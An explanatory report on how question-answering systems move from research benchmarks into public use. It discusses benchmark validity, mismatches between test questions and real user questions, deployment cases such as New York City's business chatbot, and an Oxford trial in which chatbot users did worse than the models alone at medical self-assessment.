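# Question-answering systems outside the laboratory: hidden harms and the limits of predicting downstream impact

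## How question-answering systems move from research into use

A question-answering system is software that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. The term covers programs that find a sentence in a manual, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Systems in the 1960s and 1970s used databases that experts had compiled by hand to answer questions about one season of baseball or the rocks Apollo astronauts brought back from the Moon. Today more than a billion people ask such systems questions on almost any subject.

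Researchers compare question-answering systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The people who later use a system ask other questions, for their own reasons, and act on the answers, sometimes in ways that affect people who never asked it anything. How well benchmark scores predict those effects, and how much researchers could have known about them in advance, depends partly on how the systems work and partly on how many people handle them between research and use.

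### From a single passage to a chat assistant

In the simplest design, the system receives a question and a passage and has to find the answer in the passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built a widely used benchmark for this task, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). They paid online workers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions on each paragraph, and highlight the answers. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one passage explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The reference answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

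Exact match and F1 are two ways to score a system's reply against a reference answer. Exact match gives credit only if the two are identical, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the reply, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference answer is "gravity" and a system replies "under gravity". Exact match is 0, but P is 1/2 and R is 1, so F1 is 2/3. The reply "Earth's pull", which many teachers would accept, scores 0 on both measures.

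People lose points under these rules too. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against those of the others, the worker's answers reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. The mismatches were mostly over inessential words ("monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough"). Their own model scored an F1 of 51.0%. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), by September 2018 the best system had passed the human F1 score of 91.22 on a revised version of the dataset.

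People with real questions seldom have the paragraph that contains the answer. DrQA, the program introduced in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017), therefore starts with a search. It compares the words and word pairs in the question with those in about five million Wikipedia articles and keeps the five closest matches. A neural network then processes the paragraphs of those five articles and returns the short stretch of text that it rates most likely to be the answer.

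The network scored 69.5% exact match on SQuAD questions when given the right paragraph, but only 27.1% when it had all of Wikipedia to search. The search step found an article containing the answer for 77.8% of the questions, so it was not the main cause of the drop. Even when given the correct article, but not the paragraph, the system reached only 49.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to sentences that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, and to questions that workers wrote with one paragraph in view and that can become ambiguous without it. These 2017 figures don't show how well current systems search, but they do show that a score can fall sharply when the setting changes, even if the questions and scoring rule stay the same and the network nearly so.

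DrQA can only copy out text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system writes its answer. A search component fetches passages relevant to the question, and a language model (a neural network that produces text piece by piece) composes an answer from those passages and from what it retained from training. The original version used passages from an index of Wikipedia. Engineers can swap in a newer index when facts change, and anyone with access can inspect the passages. Because the answer is no longer a quotation, it can differ from what the passages say.

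Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models with further training for conversation. They may answer from training alone or search the web first, and a conversation can last many turns. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that people can mix requests for information, personal disclosures and tasks for the model in one conversation. A reference answer for such a conversation is hard to define. With AI search summaries, a person types an ordinary search and the answer appears above the links, whether or not they wanted one.

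### From a paper to the people an answer affects

Release means making a model, dataset or code available to others, while deployment means putting a system in front of people who act on its answers. One organisation may release work that another deploys years later, and some released work is never deployed. A project at the aircraft maker Airbus shows the steps fairly clearly.

Airbus pilots rely on the Flight Crew Operating Manual, which runs to thousands of pages. In *A question-answering system for aircraft pilots' documentation*, Arnold, Dupont and colleagues (2020) described a system that would let pilots ask questions about the manual in plain language. They credited much of the recent progress in question answering to the release of general-purpose language models such as Google's BERT. The software company deepset describes a later stage in *Question Answering in the Cockpit*, a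 customer story that also advertises its product.

Airbus had found that pilots get much of their information from tables, so it turned to TaPas, a Google model that answers questions about tables. Google's researchers controlled what data TaPas was trained on, which test results they published, and the terms on which others could use the model. After releasing it, they had little control over who used it or for what. The next step from research to use involved deepset, whose open-source toolkit Haystack combines search components and models into a working system. The toolkit's makers control how the parts fit together, but not which documents go in.

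Airbus controlled the adaptation. Its team invited operations experts, some of whom had helped to write the manual, to come up with questions a pilot might ask and to mark the answers. For the tables, the team filled in 240 question templates with different values. The language model could take in only about 200 words at a time, so a passage on engine failure might arrive without the heading that identifies the engine. No general benchmark would have revealed this problem, which the team dealt with by attaching the headings to the passages as extra data. Airbus would have been responsible for catching a mistake at this stage, even though the model came from elsewhere.

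As the potential deployer, Airbus also decides whether pilots get the system, in which situations, and with what warnings. A pilot would control the wording of the question and, if there were time, could check the answer against the manual, but passengers would have no control. At the time of deepset's account, the system was not yet in use on passenger flights. Alexandre Arnold of Airbus said it needed more work on robustness "before any imaginable deployment", while deepset suggested that it was already fit for engineering and pilot training. A new system would have to outperform the keyword search of the digital manual that pilots already had, which worked quite well for experienced pilots.

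### Three sources of harm

Harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as lost wages, an untreated illness or a refused tenancy. Risk is the prospect of harm, and it rises with the harm's likelihood and severity. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for major conferences on language technology, asks authors whether they have discussed the risks of their work. Its guidance does not define risk but gives examples, including disinformation, surveillance and the energy cost of training. It distinguishes harms that arise when a system is used as intended and works correctly, when it is used as intended but gives incorrect results, and when someone misuses it. ACL 2021's *Ethics Review Questions* had already drawn the same distinction for technology that could reach users outside the research group.

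A question-answering system may harm people even when it is used as intended and answers correctly. Search summaries are a plausible case. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the Pew Research Center followed 900 American adults through almost 70,000 Google searches in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% of the time when none did. Fewer clicks hurt a website that depends on visits, even if every summary is accurate and even if the site's own page supplied the answer. The summaries may not account for the whole difference, since Google may show them more often for questions that lead to few clicks anyway.

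New York City's business chatbot gave wrong answers when used as the city intended. The city launched it in October 2023, built on Microsoft's AI service, and promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". When reporters asked whether businesses could take their workers' tips or refuse cash, it said they could. Both answers were false, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) explained. The chatbot also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy.

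The waiter and the tenant in these examples are third parties who did not ask the question and would probably never see the answer. The reporters' tests showed that the answers were wrong, but could not measure how many owners acted on them, or how many would have got the law wrong from the city's web pages alone. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the new mayor planned to close it.

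Misuse is the use of a system against its stated purpose. It can be malicious, as when someone has a chat assistant write false news reports. It can also be careless, as it would be if a pilot used the Airbus prototype in a real emergency.

Whether a wrong answer counts as misuse can depend on who states the system's purpose. After the first reports about the New York chatbot, the city gave its web page a more prominent warning, which THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quoted: "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice". Taken literally, this means that a business owner who asks about workers' tips and trusts the reply is misusing the chatbot, although the city had offered it for such questions. A deployer can therefore reclassify a wrong answer in the intended use as misuse by editing a web page, without changing the software.

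### Who asks, and about what

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a digest of an interview in the newsletter Big Technology, reports that it had 1.2 billion users a week by November, and that queries people would once have typed into a search engine had reached about 20% of Google's volume. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's own summaries had over 2.5 billion users a month in May 2026, and that AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, had passed 1 billion. These are all the companies' own counts, and they cover different periods and many of the same people, so they cannot be added together.

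United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* breaks down messages by subject for June 2025. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, made up 29%. Information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24%, and writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. Computer programming accounted for only 4.2%. In August 2026 OpenAI still listed practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses.

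OpenAI also sorts messages by what the user wants. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), "asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting information or a task done. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the company's figures for mid-2025, when users sent 18 billion messages a week, of which roughly 49% were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. That makes nearly 9 billion asking messages a week. If one answer in a thousand were wrong, a rate chosen purely for illustration, users would receive almost 9 million wrong answers every week. The same error rate would produce about eleven wrong answers on the 10,570 SQuAD questions that Chen and colleagues used to score DrQA.

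People use these systems differently in different settings. OpenAI found that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as elsewhere, while "asking" is the largest category outside work. But *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that requests for information and requests to improve existing content together make up almost 60% of prompts in Microsoft's office assistant. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that politics takes up a larger share of conversations in authoritarian countries and where the press is less free, and that people there also seek information more. They may have fewer other places to check an answer.

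Most of these numbers come from the companies that run the systems. Outside researchers can study only the conversations they can get, and their samples can be quite unusual. All the participants in *How People Use ChatGPT* did paid online piecework and agreed to sell their chat histories, and two thirds were men. OpenAI has better data on users' languages, which bear directly on benchmarks. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). By contrast, the workers who wrote the SQuAD questions all lived in the United States or Canada and based the questions on English Wikipedia articles.

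## What a benchmark score leaves out

Suppose a system answers 91% of a benchmark's questions correctly. That figure describes its performance on one set of questions under one scoring rule, but people usually conclude something broader, such as that the system is reliable about facts or that it will be right nine times in ten when the public uses it. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The same score can be good evidence for one conclusion and weak evidence for another, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying what it is valid for.

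### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to language models and describes two checks that go back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

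Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of whether models get facts right, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A high score is good evidence that a system can produce obscure names and dates. It is less clear that a high score is evidence of factual accuracy in general, since most chatbot answers run to several paragraphs, and Wei and colleagues say it remains an open question whether accuracy in short answers correlates with accuracy in long ones.

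At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi put the SimpleQA benchmark's questions to Google Search. In early 2026, about 91% of the AI summaries it could assess contained the right answer, but only 39% contained the right answer and had every claim supported by the pages they cited. A summary may give the correct year a museum opened but name the wrong founder, and the benchmark has no reference answer for the founder. Oumi used AI models to judge the summaries and checked their judgments by hand on small samples. It also sells tools for building such judges. Oumi defended its choice of benchmark partly by noting that Google's models get similar scores on SimpleQA and Google's corrected version of it, within about three percentage points. But the corrected version reuses SimpleQA's questions, so the two scores were very unlikely to differ much.

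External validity concerns whether a result holds elsewhere, with other questions, documents or users. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested this for SQuAD. The researchers repeated the original question-writing process, with nearly the same instructions, on four new bodies of text, and ran more than 100 existing systems on the new questions. On fresh Wikipedia articles, the systems' F1 scores differed from the old ones by only 1.5 points on average. Their scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their own scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the same three sets. So the questions about reviews were not much harder for people, at least for people who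 study question answering. The systems are from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current ones.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions under which a benchmark score carries over to new questions. The error on a test is the average of the errors on its individual questions. This average is a good estimate of the error on new questions if the test questions played no part in building the system, there are enough of them, and they are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones. Fresh Wikipedia questions roughly satisfied the last condition, but questions about Amazon reviews did not. Conclusions about a different population of questions require further assumptions and evidence for them.

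### Conditions that the test holds fixed

A program can grade answers quickly only if each question has a single answer that doesn't change, so benchmark makers remove much of what makes real questions difficult. Wei and colleagues are unusually explicit about how they did this. Their question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask which city or which company. They had to name a season when asking who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, because the answer might change. Every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023. ChatGPT corrected the grammar, and a second person then had to arrive at the same answer independently.

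These rules work. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the disagreements suggested that only about 3% of the questions or reference answers were faulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has similar rules for one of its tests, even though the questions were meant to reflect what users ask. Each question must cover one fact and have one correct answer, and the fact must either never change or come with a date.

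*Beyond Accurate Answers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a question-answering system that researchers at Amazon deployed in the internal search portal of a large technology company. They collected all 5.7 million queries that employees typed over ten weeks in 2021. Of these, 62% had three words or fewer, such as "self review" or "preferred browsers", whereas the system's training data consisted of long, grammatical questions with short factual answers.

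The team read 600 of the system's answers closely and sorted them into eight types. Only two types, "perfect" and "irrelevant", correspond to right and wrong on a benchmark. The value of answers in the other six depended on something outside the text. The system answered the query "preferred browsers" by saying that Chrome was preferred, which was true for one product. It answered a query about a team's office hours with a date in June 2019.

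One employee asked whether dogs were allowed in a particular office building. The system found the words "no dogs are permitted", which would have scored 100% on exact match, but they came from a five-year-old newsletter. The answer may still have been true, but anyone with a dog would have had to look further. SQuAD could not have exposed this problem, because the passage that comes with each question is by definition the right place to look.

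Some answers that a benchmark would count as wrong were useful. An incomplete or irrelevant answer sometimes led an employee to the right document, and fewer than half of the answers came from documents that the ordinary search ranked in its top ten. A benchmark score can therefore understate a system's value as well as overstate it. Zhou and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the evidence on usefulness comes largely from five interviews.

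The portal also had to handle queries that had no good answer. It showed an answer only when the system's confidence was high enough, which happened for 7% of queries. In the original SQuAD, every question has an answer in its passage, so a system that declines to answer can only lose points. SimpleQA records "not attempted" separately, which is an improvement, but every question still has a correct answer.

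Finally, a benchmark score leaves out how people use the system. In a benchmark, a program compares each answer with a reference. Outside the test, people decide what to tell the system, how much of the reply to read and whether to believe it. In one Oxford-led trial, people using a chatbot for medical decisions did far worse than the chatbot did alone.

### From error rates to expected harm

A simple formula shows how much of this matters for harm, and where a benchmark score fits in. Sort the questions people ask into types, such as everyday facts, medicine doses and tenancy law. Then

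expected harm = N × Σ (share × error rate × chance of acting × severity)

where N is the number of questions over some period and Σ means adding up over all the types. Share is the fraction of questions that belong to a type. Error rate is the fraction of those that the system gets wrong. Chance of acting is the probability that a user relies on a wrong answer instead of ignoring or correcting it. Severity is the average harm when that happens, to the user or to anyone else, in whatever unit suits the case.

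The formula covers only harm from wrong answers, so it leaves out harm from correct ones, such as a website losing visitors to an accurate summary. It also treats each error separately, although a million people making the same mistake could be worse than a million people making different ones. To decide whether a system should replace the search engine, leaflet or helpline that people use now, one would calculate the same sum for both and compare them.

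A benchmark accuracy score is

score = 1 − Σ (benchmark share × error rate)

A benchmark score doesn't include the number of users, how likely they are to act on an answer, or how severe the harm would be. It includes error rates only as an average, weighted by each question type's share of the benchmark. Unless the testers also publish results for each type, nobody can recover the individual error rates and reweight them.

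In a hypothetical example, a system wrongly answers 4% of questions about everyday facts and 30% of questions about medicine doses. The table shows the results for two mixes of these questions.

| Mix (everyday facts / doses) | Score | Wrong everyday answers per million | Wrong dose answers per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 2% | 95.5% | 39,200 | 6,000 |
| 80% / 20% | 90.8% | 32,000 | 60,000 |

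The system is identical in both rows. If the benchmark has the 98/2 mix and a pharmacy chain's customers have the 80/20 mix, the published score is 95.5%, but the customers get ten times as many wrong doses as they would if their questions had the benchmark's mix. Even if the system were scored on the customers' questions, the score would drop by less than five points, to 90.8%.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of users act on a wrong everyday answer, causing 1 unit of harm each, and a fifth act on a wrong dose, causing 100 units each. With the 98/2 mix, everyday facts account for 87% of the wrong answers but 14% of the harm. Halving the error rate on everyday facts would raise the benchmark score by two points but prevent only about 7% of the harm.

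News coverage of Oumi's test shows how easily people skip these steps. TechSpot reported that Google users could be seeing more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. That figure comes from multiplying about 5 trillion searches a year by an error rate of one in ten, then dividing by the number of hours in a year. It assumes that every search produces an AI summary, though many do not, and that summaries for real searches are wrong as often as those for SimpleQA questions.

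Google objected to that last step. A company spokesperson said SimpleQA does not reflect what people actually search for, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The objection is right, though Google has an interest in making it. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, which makes the set harder than a typical search for a shop's opening hours. But it also excludes vague questions and changing facts, where a search summary might do worse. SimpleQA therefore cannot show whether the error rate on real searches is lower or higher than 9%. The Decoder also noted that the test did not establish whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

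The companies that run these systems already have some of the information that a benchmark score leaves out. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare and that over 40 million people send one each day. These figures show how common one broad type of question is. It is harder to estimate how likely users are to act on an answer and how severe any resulting harm would be, because someone has to find out what users did next.

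### How real questions differ from test questions

How much a benchmark's mix of questions matters depends on how far it differs from the mix in real use, and on whether benchmark makers check. The broadest review of their practices, by Bean and colleagues, began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers clearly off the topic, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was said to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what evidence was given that the scores measured what was claimed.

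Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact match scoring appeared in 81.3% and was the only scoring method in 40.7%. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. For the rest, readers could not easily tell whether a difference between two systems was real or due to chance. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors claimed. In 12.3% of cases, the authors simply took their questions from datasets that were easy to get.

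Taking benchmark questions from convenient sources can introduce odd biases. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. They also judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but they have doubts about treating its score as a measure of logical reasoning.

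The review covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, not only question answering, and it leaves out those that companies release without peer review. Some of its categories required judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the 16% figure for statistical testing would still be low even with a fair amount of miscoding.

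*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apple employees, classified 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. A language model did the sorting, and two doctors who checked a sample of 80 found its labels reasonable 97% of the time. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the questions, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Preventive care made up 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits. New symptoms made up about 24% of each.

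Doctors' visits are an imperfect comparison because people may ask a chatbot about things they would never book an appointment for. The paper cites a study of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved assessing symptoms or managing a condition. Those categories don't match the benchmark's, but they suggest that the gap in chronic care could be smaller than the one between 5.5% of benchmark questions and 39% of visits. Only 4.6% of questions explicitly concerned someone over 65, but the true share may be higher, since a 70-year-old who asks about ibuprofen may not mention their age. The benchmark also includes 3,271 prompts about sleep and fitness generated from 857 case studies. Leaving them out raises the share for chronic disease only to 6.7%, so they do not explain why it is low.

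Questions about self-harm and suicidal thoughts made up less than 0.7% of the total. Of the 73 that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 came from a collection of forum posts and only 9 from the newer group of benchmarks, which includes simulated conversations with a chatbot. Nine questions are too few to establish much, since a system that fails on a quarter of such conversations would still get all nine right about 8% of the time. Rajkomar and colleagues say that they found missing evidence, and that systems may or may not perform worse on the neglected questions. In the harm formula, these question types have high severity and an error rate that nobody has measured well.

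The same mismatch appears outside medicine. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 climate questions that people had put to chatbots with about 3,000 from the two parts of a benchmark called ClimaQA. About 60% of the benchmark questions were meant for looking up a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covers. Language models had generated ClimaQA's questions from textbooks, which probably explains much of the difference. Other benchmarks may be closer to what people ask.

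For *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,077 real information-seeking queries by hand, trained classifiers on the labels, and ran the classifiers on more than 1.8 million prompts from four public collections. About 40% of the prompts sought information. Of those, 60% were "analytical", meaning that a good reply requires comparison, judgement or advice. The rest were factoid queries, which a single verifiable source can settle. A benchmark with one short reference answer per question therefore does not directly test how well a system answers most information-seeking queries in these collections.

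The researchers also placed 37% of the information-seeking queries in domains where a bad answer could have serious consequences. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a query's domain is at best a rough guide to how much harm a bad answer could do. The largest domain, moral values and religion, includes the question of whether a courthouse wedding makes a later ceremony less special. Health accounted for 9.1% and money for 7.4%.

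Ceron and colleagues then tested three models from 2026, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on a set of fairness and safety criteria. The average failure rate was 6.35% on factoid queries and 10.38% on analytical ones. The gap was widest on a criterion called overreliance, where the models failed on 7.33% of factoid queries and 21.29% of analytical ones. A response fails this criterion if it offers guidance without suitable caveats or a suggestion to consult a professional. Whether that is a failure depends on the question and on one's view of caveats, and the team acknowledges that its criteria reflect particular values. Letting the models search the web produced no consistent improvement. It significantly improved factual accuracy, which the team measured only for factoid queries, in just one of the three models.

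An AI judge scored the answers. On a sample that people had also labelled, it caught 75% of the failures, and 87% of the answers it flagged were real failures. All the queries were in English and from people who had agreed to share them, and the collections date from 2023 to 2025. WildSEEK is still more useful for estimating harm than a single accuracy score, because it gives the share of queries and the failure rate for each type of question. It has no data on what users did with the answers.

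Even a benchmark with an accurate mix of questions goes out of date. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found that the prompts people sent to one free chatbot service changed between April 2023 and May 2024, and differed far more between places. They trained small models on prompts from one period, group of users or place and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons with models trained on prompts from the test setting. The abstract calls this a "73% average loss", which is easy to misread as a fall in accuracy. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin, so the figure shows that the match between training and use matters, but not how much worse the answers became.

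### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks became popular because they made progress in AI easier to judge. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace them to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA had spent years funding AI projects that promised a great deal, without a good way to tell whether any of them was making progress. DARPA began to require shared tasks, public training data and scoring on data that the researchers had not seen, so teams could no longer choose a flattering demonstration. Benchmarks still have this advantage, and they are easy to repeat. Anyone can run SimpleQA's 4,326 short questions on a new model and compare the result with earlier ones, while a trial with human users requires recruiting people again each time.

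Benchmarks are also quite good at ranking systems. In the SQuAD experiment, scores fell sharply on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, but a system's old score still closely predicted its new one. Even on the reviews, a straight line accounted for about 90% of the variation. Miller and colleagues also found no sign that years of competition on the same test questions had inflated the scores. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes the same pattern in image recognition and credits the computer scientist Moritz Hardt with the general argument that rankings tend to carry over to new data but accuracy figures do not. The paper also calls specific accuracy numbers "essentially meaningless". That is too strong, because SQuAD scores on new Wikipedia articles closely matched the original ones, which shows that the numbers are meaningful for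 questions like those in the test.

The evidence on rankings is also limited, because Miller and colleagues changed the text but kept almost everything else the same, including the way workers wrote questions and the rule that the answer must appear in the passage. A change in the mix of question types can reverse a ranking. Suppose the invented system above has a rival that is wrong on only 2% of everyday facts but on 60% of medicine doses. The rival scores higher with the 98/2 mix (96.8% to 95.5%) but lower with the 80/20 mix (86.4% to 90.8%).

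The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-4o is ahead if only correct answers count. Wei and colleagues suggest that users with a particular purpose could subtract a penalty for each wrong answer, and Claude moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about 0.4 of a point. Someone looking for ideas to check later might reasonably prefer GPT-4o, while someone who will act on the answer might prefer Claude. The penalty crudely accounts for the severity of errors, and someone who knows how the answers will be used has to set it.

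A ranking also does not show whether the best system is good enough to deploy, which depends on actual error rates and on what people use now. Benchmark makers often improve the ranking in ways that make those rates harder to estimate. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Google's corrected version, first cut the set from 4,326 questions to 3,095 by removing questions that shared a source, with a preference for keeping those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. This leaves more room for future models to improve but makes the error rate on the test a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use.

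## Trials with people who use the answers

A benchmark measures how often a system is right. Someone deciding whether to see a doctor has to reach the right conclusion themselves, and that is a separate thing to measure, because people ignore some good answers and see through some bad ones. Roughly,

user accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of conversations in which the system gives a right answer, r is the share of those in which the user adopts it, and c is the share of the other conversations in which the user still reaches the right answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an incorrect answer from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. Over-reliance lowers c and under-reliance lowers r. A benchmark score at best estimates a, and only for questions already written out in full. To measure r and c, researchers have to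 give the system to people and check what they conclude.

### The Oxford trial

A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 did this for medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people work out what might be wrong with them and where to go for care. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks described above.)

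Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right course of action, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each scenario might involve, and their combined lists became the answer key.

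The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the answer key.

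The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models. The table compares these results with the results when people were involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
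| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. In their abstract, Bean and colleagues describe the chatbot users as "no better than the control group", which is accurate for the choice of action but understates how much worse they did at naming conditions.

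The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. The models had a smaller advantage over people here than in identifying the conditions. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, found that language models alone choose the right level of care 58% to 76% of the time, compared with 47% to 62% for laypeople.

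Despite the poor results, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the information was lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. Fewer than 34.5% of users then named one, so r was at most about half, even if no user reached a right answer without the chatbot's help. A more knowledgeable model might therefore not solve the problem. If a increased to 100% and r stayed at half, 50% of users would name a relevant condition, barely more than in the 2024 control group.

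To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One user given the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

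The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot's first suggestion was correct, but it added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the chatbot focused on a single term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the case. A chatbot gave one user in the UK part of an American phone number and recommended calling the Australian emergency line.

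Small differences in wording could change the advice a great deal. Two people given the headache scenario, which described a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces the replies. One suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room and an over-the-counter painkiller. The other told the user to go to the emergency room. That user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would probably have asked about.

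Users then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two of the users in the sample seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions.

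The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. One match was enough, which favored long lists, and participants kept theirs short. The scoring is less likely to explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, since both groups answered the same question in the same form.

### Two tests that failed to predict the result

Developers usually test medical chatbots with exam questions, and sometimes with simulated patients. The Oxford team tried both methods to see whether either could have been used to predict problems.

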